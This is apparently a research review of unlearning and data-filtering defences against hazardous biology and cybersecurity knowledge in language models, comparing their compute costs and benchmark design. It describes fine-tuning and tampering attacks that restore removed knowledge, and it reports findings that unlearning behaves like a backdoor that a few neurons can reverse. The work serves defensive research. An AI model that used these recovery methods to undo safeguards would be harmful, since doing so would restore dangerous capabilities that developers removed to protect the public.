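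Filtering looks more demanding when measured in chip time. The filtering run used 80 H100s for about a day and a half, or roughly 2,900 chip-hours, which is about 18% of the roughly 15,600 that training took. The share may be this high because the chips spent much of the filtering run waiting for data. At $4 per chip-hour, filtering would cost about $11,500 and retraining about $62,500. However, the developer can reuse the filtered data for later models, and O'Brien and colleagues made little effort to optimise the filter.

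### What the filter removed

The next table compares three versions of the filter. The multiple-choice test uses 868 WMDP-Bio questions, leaving out 405 that three language models could answer from the choices alone. In the completion test, the model is given each choice separately as a continuation of the question, and its answer is the one to which it assigns the highest probability. Guessing scores 25% on both tests.

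| Filter | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, completion | MMLU | Above-chance MMLU kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 100% |
| Keywords only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 91% |
| Keywords, plus classifier for the last 50 billion tokens | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 99% |
| Keywords and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 95% |

All three filters brought completion accuracy close to chance, but at least half of the above-chance multiple-choice accuracy remained. Some of the remaining accuracy may come from skill at eliminating wrong answers rather than knowledge of biology. The MMLU losses are small and don't correspond to the amount of text each filter removed, so some of the variation is probably random.

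In a test that included ordinary web pages, the keyword search alone caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. The classifier is meant to keep such harmless documents from being discarded.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology over about 10,000 steps. The models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by circuit breaking (RR in Che and colleagues' comparison). Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but restored no hazardous knowledge to the filtered models.

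Filtering doesn't stop a model from using hazardous facts in the prompt. The filtered models did well on questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with such passages.

Filtering's advantage over unlearning also depends on how the filter works. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered medical text from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, either by dropping whole documents or by hiding only the medical tokens within them. At the largest size, models trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many fine-tuning tokens as RMU models to match an unfiltered model on medical text, while models trained with token hiding needed 13 times as many.

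Hiding tokens also removed more knowledge in the first place than filtering out whole documents. An unfiltered model could match the token-filtered model's error on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the training compute, compared with 1/30 to match the document-filtered model. Both filters became more effective as models grew, but even a small increase in labelling errors made token filtering much less effective.

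### Selective GradienT Masking

A filter can't remove hazardous texts that its labels miss, so the model learns from them. Cloud and colleagues developed gradient routing partly to address this. It reserves part of the network for the target knowledge and limits how much the labelled target texts can change the rest. Deleting the reserved part after training removes the knowledge.

Unlabelled texts on the same subject may also change mainly the reserved part, an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. In one experiment, they confined updates for the word "California" to a single dimension of the model's activations. The words most closely aligned with that dimension after training included "Oregon" and "Sacramento", although the team had not confined updates for those words.

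Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined the idea into Selective GradienT Masking (SGTM). They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units for biology. Training then depended on the label:

- **Biology articles** update only the reserved weights. The method computes the gradient for the whole model, then sets it to zero everywhere else.
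- **A random 10% of the other articles** pass through the model with the reserved weights switched off, so that the model learns to work without them.
- **All remaining articles** train the whole model in the ordinary way.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The original version of gradient routing blocked gradients as they passed back through the activations, which also disturbed the updates to other layers. SGTM blocks only the final weight updates, and models trained with it retained more general knowledge for the same training compute.

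Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed biology articles, and the strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science. They converted each model's prediction error into a compute penalty. A 5% penalty means an unfiltered model could reach the same error with 5% less compute, so a good method should have a high penalty on biology and a low one elsewhere.

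| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and earth science | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The SGTM paper reports a 5% penalty on general knowledge in one place and 6% in another. The filtered models did better than the unfiltered one on general knowledge because they were trained with the same compute on fewer subjects. That gain would almost disappear if the filtered subject were a tiny part of the data, as hazardous biology usually is.

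The 5% figure leaves out most of the damage to neighbouring science. SGTM's penalty in those subjects was 38%, compared with 7% for the weak filter, although SGTM also removed more biology. At checkpoints with equal error on the neighbouring subjects, SGTM had removed more biology than either filter. Even the weak filter did some harm to these subjects, which supports the view that some loss of neighbouring knowledge is unavoidable.

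The team then fine-tuned each model on an equal mix of biology and other text until its error on biology matched the unfiltered model's.

| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

Relearning biology after SGTM took about two-thirds as many tokens as the roughly 137 million biology tokens in the original training data. SGTM's slightly weaker general knowledge could have slowed its relearning, so Shilov and colleagues also tested filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at the same general error as SGTM. In that comparison, SGTM took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered model, which suggests that it is as durable as filtering but not more so.

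SGTM has a clearer advantage when labels are missing. In a test on children's stories in English and Spanish, 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) was left unlabelled. After the reserved weights were deleted, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 1 million Spanish tokens. Less Spanish leaked into the rest of the network as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, but all of these are very small, and Spanish is easy to tell apart from English.

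*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) tested a related method on models of up to 5 billion parameters. The method adds a small removable module for each sensitive subject, such as virology or cybersecurity. Its results stayed close to those of filtered models at every size, apart from one anomaly in retained virology at 5 billion parameters. A single training run can also supply several versions of a model, whereas filtering would need five runs to produce five versions with different subjects removed.

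With half the labels missing, the new method removed much more knowledge than filtering did. Its model's error on the removed subjects matched that of an ordinary model trained with 60% of the compute, while the filtered model's error matched that of one trained with 85%. But the relearning test used only about half a million tokens per subject, so it doesn't show how the method would withstand a long attack.

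### How long does filtering last?

Filtering was much less effective against fine-tuning in a study of protein models by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Oxford and elsewhere. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters to fill in missing amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Biologists use such models to predict the effects of mutations. The team removed viral proteins from the training data and, in the strictest version, similar proteins from other organisms.

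In the 650-million-parameter model, the strictest version of the filter lowered the probability assigned to the correct amino acid by about 15% on viral proteins and less than 1% on others. Larger models lost more of their ability on viral proteins. But in the 3-billion-parameter model, most of the loss was on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and predictions of mutation effects barely changed for the influenza family.

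Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored the lost performance. For the largest model, this took at most 24 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ operations), which would cost less than $80. Pretraining the same model took about 5,700 exaFLOPs, so the fine-tuning used at most 0.4% as much compute. The fine-tuning also made the model slightly worse on non-viral proteins.

Recovery took more compute in larger models, both in total and as a share of pretraining compute. Rathi and Radford found that this share fell as language models grew, so it isn't clear whether filtering will become harder to undo, relative to pretraining compute, in larger models.

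UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* earlier described filtering as potentially more than ten times as effective against fine-tuning as defences added after training. The protein result is consistent with this, because a defence can last ten times longer than another and still be cheap to break. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filtering in O'Brien and colleagues' language model would take about 10 hours on an H200 and cost about $50.

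These estimates assume that the attacker already has suitable data and knows how to fine-tune a model. Viral protein sequences are mostly public, but data on other hazards may be harder to find. Maiwald and colleagues also trained only one model for each combination of size and filter. Their results show that filtering can be cheap to undo, but they don't show that unlearning would last longer, because the study didn't compare the two.

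A filtered model is still a good standard for judging whether knowledge is gone, but it isn't an upper limit on resistance to relearning. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models, which were also trained against some of the removed texts, resisted relearning far longer than models that were only filtered.

### Compute as a share of pretraining

The table gives each approach's extra compute as a percentage of one ordinary pretraining run. SAM and TAR represent short robust fine-tuning, and UNDO represents distillation at the setting that matched a filtered model's resistance.

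| Method | If the model is not yet trained | If the model already exists |
|---|---|---|
| SAM | 0.0006% | 0.0006% |
| TAR | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| UNDO | 48–107% | 48–107% |
| SGTM | about 5% | about 105% |
| Filtering | 0.6–0.8% | about 101% |

These figures rest on several assumptions:

- **SAM and TAR** use the earlier estimates for an 8-billion-parameter model, pretrained on a trillion tokens at six operations per weight per token.
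- **UNDO's range** includes the teacher's computation and comes from very small models, so it may not hold for large ones.
- **SGTM's figure** assumes that the 5% penalty on general knowledge stays the same in larger models and that the developer trains longer to make up for it. It leaves out labelling and the larger loss in neighbouring science.
- **Filtering's range** uses O'Brien and colleagues' count of about 8.3 operations per weight per token for training, which includes some repeated work to save memory. At the usual six, filtering would take 0.8–1.2%.

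The figures exclude tuning, staff time and idle chips, and the methods they cover don't protect equally well. SAM takes the least compute but fails after a few passes of relearning, while TAR resists relearning better but made the model less fluent.

For a model that hasn't been trained yet, filtering offers the best trade-off in the table. It takes under 1% of the training compute, does little measured harm to general capability, and resists fine-tuning better than ordinary unlearning. SGTM takes more compute but may be worth it when labels are unreliable. For an existing model, filtering means retraining, which takes about 1,000 times as much compute as TAR and is hard to justify unless the hazard is serious. A developer can avoid this extra compute by waiting to filter the next model's data, but that does nothing about copies of the old model that people have already downloaded.

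## Are the tradeoffs that papers report comparable?

The figures for SAM, TAR, UNDO and data filtering come from different papers, and each team chose its own model, attack and capability test. Ranking the methods by these figures makes sense only if the tests measure roughly the same thing. Two teams that tested SAM, for example, reached nearly opposite conclusions.

### Two verdicts on SAM

Fan and colleagues attacked their SAM models with one to three passes over 20 to 60 forget examples and found that SAM helped substantially. Lee and colleagues ran up to 500 steps of relearning at each of ten learning rates, kept the most damaging result, and found that SAM's resistance deteriorated under this attack.

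Both results can be right if SAM delays relearning without preventing it. Suppose an attack raises accuracy from the 25% expected from guessing towards 65%, according to

$$\text{accuracy}(t)=25+40\left(1-e^{-t/\tau}\right)$$

Here t is the number of training steps, and a larger τ means slower relearning. The table compares two invented models, an undefended one with a τ of 10 and a defended one with a τ of 50.

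| Steps of relearning | Undefended | Defended | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 29% | 12 points |
| 25 | 62% | 41% | 21 points |
| 100 | 65% | 60% | 5 points |
| 500 | 65% | 65% | 0 points |

A team would report a strong defence if it stopped at 25 steps but a useless one if it stopped at 500. The published results for NPO resemble the early part of this pattern. SAM's advantage grew from 13 points after one pass over 20 examples to 22 points after three.

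The number of examples processed doesn't fully describe an attack. Three passes over 20 examples and one pass over 60 both process 60 examples, and both brought plain NPO to 63% accuracy. With SAM, accuracy reached 41% after three passes over 20 examples and 55% after one pass over 60. SAM's advantage was therefore 22 points when the attacker repeated a few texts and 8 points when the attacker used more varied ones.

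SAM's objective covers only very small weight changes. At a learning rate of 0.00001, an early step of ordinary training moves each weight by about 0.00001. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this adds up to a distance of about 0.00001 × √7,000,000,000, or 0.84, which is about 80 times the 0.01 limit on the attacks simulated in SAM training. SAM presumably helps because a loss that is flat nearby often stays fairly flat further out, but there is no reason to expect this to hold over hundreds of steps.

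The two teams also tested different things. Fan and colleagues removed a narrow subject from a large pretrained model and measured accuracy on four-choice questions. Lee and colleagues compared methods for removing a whole language, Korean, or half of basic arithmetic from small models. For Korean, they measured prediction error, which falls as soon as any of the language returns. Accuracy on four-choice questions can stay near 25% until the model has recovered enough to pick the right answer.

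A third test falls between these two in strength. In their later benchmark study, Fan and colleagues trained unlearned models on forget texts for 100 steps, with four texts per step, and NPO with SAM again resisted better than plain NPO. This support is only partly independent, because the same researcher led both papers. Li, Wang and colleagues, who required every model to keep 95% of its usefulness, found no benefit from SAM on hazardous knowledge. Together, these results suggest that SAM protects against short attacks, and that some of that protection may depend on how much usefulness the model has already lost.

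### How the main tests differ

The table compares six papers that supply many of the figures on cost and robustness.

| Paper | Base model | Capability test | Perturbation | When capability is tested | Unit of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, SAM | Zephyr-7B-beta | Zero-shot MMLU | 1–3 passes over 20–60 forget examples | Before attack | None |
| Tamirisa and colleagues, TAR | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MMLU subjects unrelated to the target | 26 fine-tuning attacks | Mainly before attack | Outer updates, number of chips |
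| Che and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MMLU, AGIEval, MT-Bench | Six kinds of tampering, with at most 16 fine-tuning steps | Before attack | Attack steps |
| Lee and colleagues, UNDO | Small models trained from scratch, Gemma-2-2B | Retained skills, five-shot MMLU on a 40% subset | Up to 500 steps, strongest of several learning rates | Before attack | Share of a filtered model's training steps |
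| Fan and colleagues, benchmark study | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MMLU and four other tests | 100 steps on forget texts, 250 on other tasks, rounding | Before attack, and after rounding | Number and type of chips |
| O'Brien and colleagues, filtering | 6.9B model trained from scratch | MMLU and other tests | About 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens | Before attack | Operations, chip-hours |

Prompt format alone can change the apparent loss of capability. A five-shot test shows the model how to answer by putting five solved questions before each real one, while a zero-shot test gives only the question. If unlearning has damaged a model's ability to follow a format, the solved examples could hide part of that damage. The 40% subset matters less because it still contains about 5,600 questions, so the random error is less than 1 point.

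MMLU scores also depend on which subjects are included. Che and colleagues measured the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct at 64%. Tamirisa and colleagues, who left out subjects related to the unlearning target, measured it at between 67% and 68%. This gap is larger than the extra 2-point loss from adding SAM to NPO. Subtracting one paper's score from another's can therefore show a capability loss that no unlearning method caused.

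Attack strength varies even more. If each example has 500 tokens, the strongest attacks on the SAM models processed about 30,000 tokens, counting repeats. The attack on the filtered models used 305 million, about 10,000 times as many. Two methods that each survived one of these attacks may both be called "robust", but the results are hardly comparable.

Capability scores from before an attack show what legitimate users have lost, while scores from afterwards show whether the attacker ended up with a usable model. Without the later scores, readers can't tell whether the attacked model fails to produce the unlearned knowledge because that knowledge was removed or because the attack broke the model.

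Compute is the easiest of these differences to correct. Readers can convert steps into operations if they know the model size, the number of tokens and the number of passes, including extras such as the teacher's pass in distillation. Hours are harder to convert because they depend on the hardware. Fan and colleagues ran their benchmark study on eight RTX A6000 workstation GPUs, while Lee's team timed its Gemma runs on an H200.

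### Unequal tuning

Most papers compare a new method, which the team knows well, with older methods that the team has to set up for the comparison. In their WMDP tests, Lee and colleagues ran SAM and RepNoise at one setting each and found no workable setting for TAR, but they tried several noise levels for their own method, UNDO. They were stricter with UNDO when testing attacks, running every attack configuration against it.

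Tuning one method more than another can distort a comparison between them. Suppose a method's scores under different settings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of five settings will beat a randomly chosen one by 3.5 points on average, and the best of 20 will beat it by 5.6. A team that tries 20 settings for its own method and one for a rival could therefore report a 5.6-point advantage even if the two methods are equally good.

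Running SAM at only one setting is risky because it is sensitive to ρ, and a value that works well for one model might work poorly for another. On Gemma, UNDO only roughly matched the other methods even though they had received little tuning, so a well-tuned SAM might have beaten it. The small-model results are stronger evidence for UNDO because its lead there was much larger.

The failure to find a workable TAR setting is also weak evidence about TAR, because the method may not suit a 2-billion-parameter model or the search may have been too short.

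### Which checkpoint counts as the result?

How researchers choose among the model versions from a training run, or among training settings, can change the capability loss they report. When Tamirisa and colleagues varied the attack weight in TAR, the standard version lost more than twice as much MMLU accuracy as a version with a lower weight, which scored only about 5 points higher on WMDP-Bio after attack.

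Lee and colleagues chose unlearning settings that kept retained performance high and forget performance low before any relearning. Che and colleagues also based their selection only on scores from before the attack. Both rules would reject a checkpoint with a slightly worse initial score but much better resistance to attack, which could make robust methods look weaker than they are.

A checkpoint chosen by its result against the final attack may just happen to resist that one attack. A developer can avoid this by choosing the checkpoint with one set of attacks and reporting its results against another. Publishing the whole curve of capability against robustness would be better still, since readers could then choose the point that suits them.

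### Written answers and two kinds of fine-tuning

Fan and colleagues addressed several of these problems in their benchmark study by running twelve methods on the same model with the same attacks. They searched the same ranges of learning rates and retain-loss weights across methods, and separately searched settings that only some methods have, such as SAM's ρ.

They also required written answers to the WMDP questions, not just a letter. A second language model then judged whether each answer implied the correct one. The entailment score is the share of answers that did. Lower is better for hazardous questions, and the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.70.

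NPO and RMU had almost the same multiple-choice accuracy, 28% and 27%, but their entailment scores were 0.02 and 0.16. RMU with LAT scored 0.21 and ELM scored 0.38, so both models could still write correct answers to many hazardous questions. Two other judges gave somewhat different scores but the same broad pattern.

A low entailment score can also come from a broken model. TAR and NPO with SAM both scored 0.00, as would a model that produced only random characters. The team found that the NPO model gave all four answer letters similarly low scores and scored strings of nonsense higher. RMU kept a more normal pattern of scores and mostly changed which letter ranked first. NPO's 28% therefore reflects general damage to the model's answers as well as missing knowledge of biology.

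For this reason, the study also tested skills that require a written answer, using GSM8K maths problems and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. Methods like NPO lost much more performance on these tests than on multiple-choice ones. RMU had the best overall balance between removal and usefulness. TAR, which the study treats as a robust extension of RMU, lost a lot of RMU's ability to write useful answers.

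The team then compared in-domain relearning, which further trained the model on the forget texts for 100 steps, with out-of-domain fine-tuning, which further trained it on one of three unrelated tasks for 250 steps. The table gives accuracy on hazardous questions for the larger Qwen2.5-14B.

| Training after unlearning | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| School-level maths (GSM8K) | 0.60 | 0.32 |
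| Judging whether one sentence implies another (MNLI) | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Rating film reviews (SST-2) | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Forget texts | 0.69 | 0.79 |

After harmless training, RMU's accuracy rose by at most 4 points, while NPO's rose by 17 to 34. After training on forget texts, RMU recovered more than NPO. Two papers that each used only one of these tests, but not the same one, would rank the methods in opposite orders.

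One plausible reason is that NPO had damaged the model's general ability to answer questions. This NPO model solved none of the GSM8K problems, and harmless training may have restored its ability to answer, exposing knowledge that NPO had not removed. RMU left that ability mostly intact, so harmless training had less to restore.

The study's final robustness ranking can favor methods that remove little, because it averages each method's rank on three measures of how much accuracy rises after an attack. If an attack raises accuracy from 0.60 to 0.65 for one method and from 0.26 to 0.41 for another, the first gets the better rank even though it removed very little. In the study, a method that trains the model to answer "I don't know" ranked above a similar method on robustness but last of the twelve methods on the balance between removal and usefulness.

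### TamperBench: attacks tuned to each model

A learning rate that breaks one model can be too low to affect another, so comparing models under one fixed attack may not be fair. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, instead tuned each attack to each model. They ran nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models and tried 40 configurations for every combination of model and attack, about 7,500 trials in all.

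For each combination, they kept the configuration that produced the most harmful answers while lowering the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than 10%. StrongREJECT, a grading model, scores harmfulness from 0 to 1 based on how fully, specifically and convincingly the tested model answers a harmful request. The worst-case score exceeded 0.74 for all 21 models, which included five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences, including TAR, LAT and RR.

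These results measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, not how well unlearning removes knowledge. But the 10% limit would be just as useful for unlearning, because it excludes attacks that succeed by wrecking the model. When Hossain and colleagues relaxed the limit to 20%, harmfulness rose further. With no limit, some models gave harmful-looking answers but had lost much of their ability to help anyone.

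The limit is relative to each model's own score before tampering, so it doesn't count any damage the defence had already done. It is also fairly close to the measurement error. A 10% drop from a score of 40% is only 4 points, and with the 560 MMLU-Pro questions the team used, a score near 40% has a random error of about 2 points.

A drop in MMLU-Pro was a reasonable sign of broad damage in these experiments. When it fell by at least 10%, each of four other tests, covering instructions, conversation, mathematics and coding, also fell by at least 10% in 79–89% of cases. This doesn't show that the other scores hold steady when MMLU-Pro does, and the incoherent GradDiff and TAR models in Che and colleagues' tests are a reason not to assume it.

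Hossain and colleagues used the defended models that each method's developers had released, so they did not risk blaming a method for their own poor tuning. But they also had to accept whatever balance of capability and robustness each developer chose. A review they cite shows why outside testing is needed. Papers on defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while tests by other teams have found that even the best defences last only several hundred.

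### TamperTest: one score for the whole attack

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, measure capability and hazardous knowledge throughout an attack. They fine-tune a model for 500 steps, test it every 100 steps, and multiply two scores each time:

$$\text{TRS}(t)=\text{Safety}(t)\times\text{Capability}(t),\qquad \text{TRI}=\int_0^T \text{TRS}(t)\,dt$$

The tamper resistance integral (TRI) sums the tamper resistance score (TRS) over the attack. Safety is 1 minus accuracy on WMDP-Bio. Capability is the average accuracy on MMLU, TruthfulQA and ARC, a set of school science questions. The published TRI values are all below 0.4, so they must be averages over the 500 steps rather than sums.

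Testing a model throughout an attack is more informative than testing it only at the end. A model that resists for 400 steps before failing is harder to misuse than one that fails at step 50, but both would get the same result on a test at the end. Testing every 100 steps is still too coarse for many unlearned models. Che and colleagues' fine-tuning attacks restored most of the unlearned knowledge in 16 steps or fewer.

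A more serious problem is that multiplying the two scores can give very different models the same result. The scores of the two invented models below stay constant throughout the attack.

| Invented model | WMDP-Bio accuracy | Safety | Capability | TRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable and hazardous | 70% | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Safe but nearly useless | 25% | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

No developer would regard these two models as equivalent. The first works well and retains all its hazardous knowledge, while the second scores at chance on biology and barely above chance on everything else.

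The problem is partly that guessing earns points on both scales. A model that guessed every answer would score about 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.19. Measuring both quantities above chance would separate the two invented models, giving 0.29 to the first and 0.09 to the second. But the hazardous model would then rank first, which is not obviously right either. How much capability is worth giving up for safety depends on the hazard, and readers can't easily see that judgment when it is built into a fixed formula.

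The published ranking has the same weakness. Dahlgren and Muhamed tested eleven models, and the best score, 0.358, went to Phi-3-Mini, an ordinary Microsoft model with no tampering defence. They suggest its carefully chosen training data may explain this by having much the same effect as filtering. A model can also do well because it never knew much biology, whether or not it resists learning more.

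LAT scored 0.321 and the undefended model scored 0.316, a gap too small to interpret. Each benchmark used only 100 questions, so an accuracy near 50% has a random error of about 5 points. For a model with a capability of 0.7, an error of that size in WMDP-Bio accuracy alone would move the score by 0.035, seven times the gap. The base models also differed, since LAT was applied to Llama 3 8B and the undefended model was Llama 3.1 8B, a later release.

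TAR came last, with a score of 0.145 in the main ranking but 0.161 in the discussion, both below the score expected from guessing. Its average capability was 0.144. Its average safety was 0.917, so it answered only about 8% of the biology questions correctly. A model that had lost only its knowledge of biology would still get about 25% by guessing, so TAR probably failed to give answers that the scoring program could read.

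Che and colleagues measured 54% on MMLU for their TAR model before any attack. Some of the difference must come from the damage done by 500 steps of fine-tuning, and some could come from how each test extracts an answer. A model that can't write coherently can score below chance when its answer is taken from generated text, because the text may not contain an answer, whereas comparing the probabilities of the four letters always produces one.

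### Scoring the answers instead of the letters

Whether unlearning appears to have worked can also depend on the scoring method. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Anthropic, November 2026), Shone and Dunlap re-tested public models that had unlearned the cybersecurity questions in WMDP and found that most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

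The re-test compared the probabilities that the model gave to the text of each answer, instead of having it pick a letter. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), 14 of 23 unlearned models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. Some models in the study scored close to 25% on the lettered test.

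This result required no attack, so the test is easy to add to any evaluation. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models stayed well above chance on the lettered test but fell almost to 25% when scored by answer probabilities, whereas some of the unlearned models showed the reverse. The subjects and base models differ, but we would expect this contrast if filtering kept the knowledge out and unlearning mainly disrupted the choice of letter.

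Shone and Dunlap also compared individual neurons before and after unlearning, and they described some methods as working like a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular kind of input. According to 新智元, cybersecurity text acts as the trigger and disrupts the model's calculations. For two such methods, K-FADE and CUT, they removed a single direction of change from the model's internal signals. The share of questions on which the correct answer ranked first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%.

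Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO (a variant of NPO) and TAR seemed to work differently. The correct answer emerged partway through the model, and later layers suppressed it. These methods had strengthened neurons that are active on nearly all text, by 3 to 50 times for most of the methods and by several hundred times for TAR. That could help explain why several of them also damage fluency, since these neurons affect nearly every answer. In some of the models, restoring a few dozen of roughly 460,000 neurons made suppressed answers rank first again.

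The count of 14 models is an imperfect measure of remaining knowledge. A model without knowledge of the subject could score above 25% on WMDP if some correct answers look more plausible than the alternatives, so a filtered reference model's score on the same questions would be a better baseline. The other nine models may also retain the knowledge, because a badly damaged model could rank the answers poorly for unrelated reasons.

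Researchers can also separate hidden knowledge from new learning by training the attacked model on some of the removed facts and testing it on others that it can't infer from them. 新智元 reports that Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger did this in 2024 and recovered 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning. The attack could not have taught the models the tested facts, so the models must still have contained them.

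### What a comparable paper should report

No single benchmark yet covers hazardous knowledge, fluency, neighbouring science and compute together. RippleBench, for example, measures damage to neighbouring topics but runs no relearning attack. Papers could still be compared if each one reported at least the following:

- Results for the same unlearning method with and without its robustness component, on the same base model, along with the number of settings tried for each method.
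- The original model's scores and the chance level for every test, with the prompt format, the number of questions and the way the test extracts an answer.
- General capability, at least one test of written answers, and at least one test of harmless knowledge near the target. All of these should appear both before and after the attack.
- Hazardous knowledge measured by answer probabilities as well as by letter choice, with a filtered reference model where the team can afford to train one.
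- Recovery curves for training on forget texts and on harmless texts. The curves should continue until recovery levels off or reaches a stated budget in tokens, and use the most damaging of several learning rates.
- The effect of rounding to 4 bits, since users often do this without meaning to attack the model.
- The rule for choosing checkpoints, and whether the attacks used to choose them are the same as the attacks in the final results.
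- Total operations for one run, including simulated attacks and teacher passes, plus the chip type, the chip-hours and the compute spent on tuning.
- The variation between at least three training runs, because many of the capability differences in this field are only 2 or 3 points.
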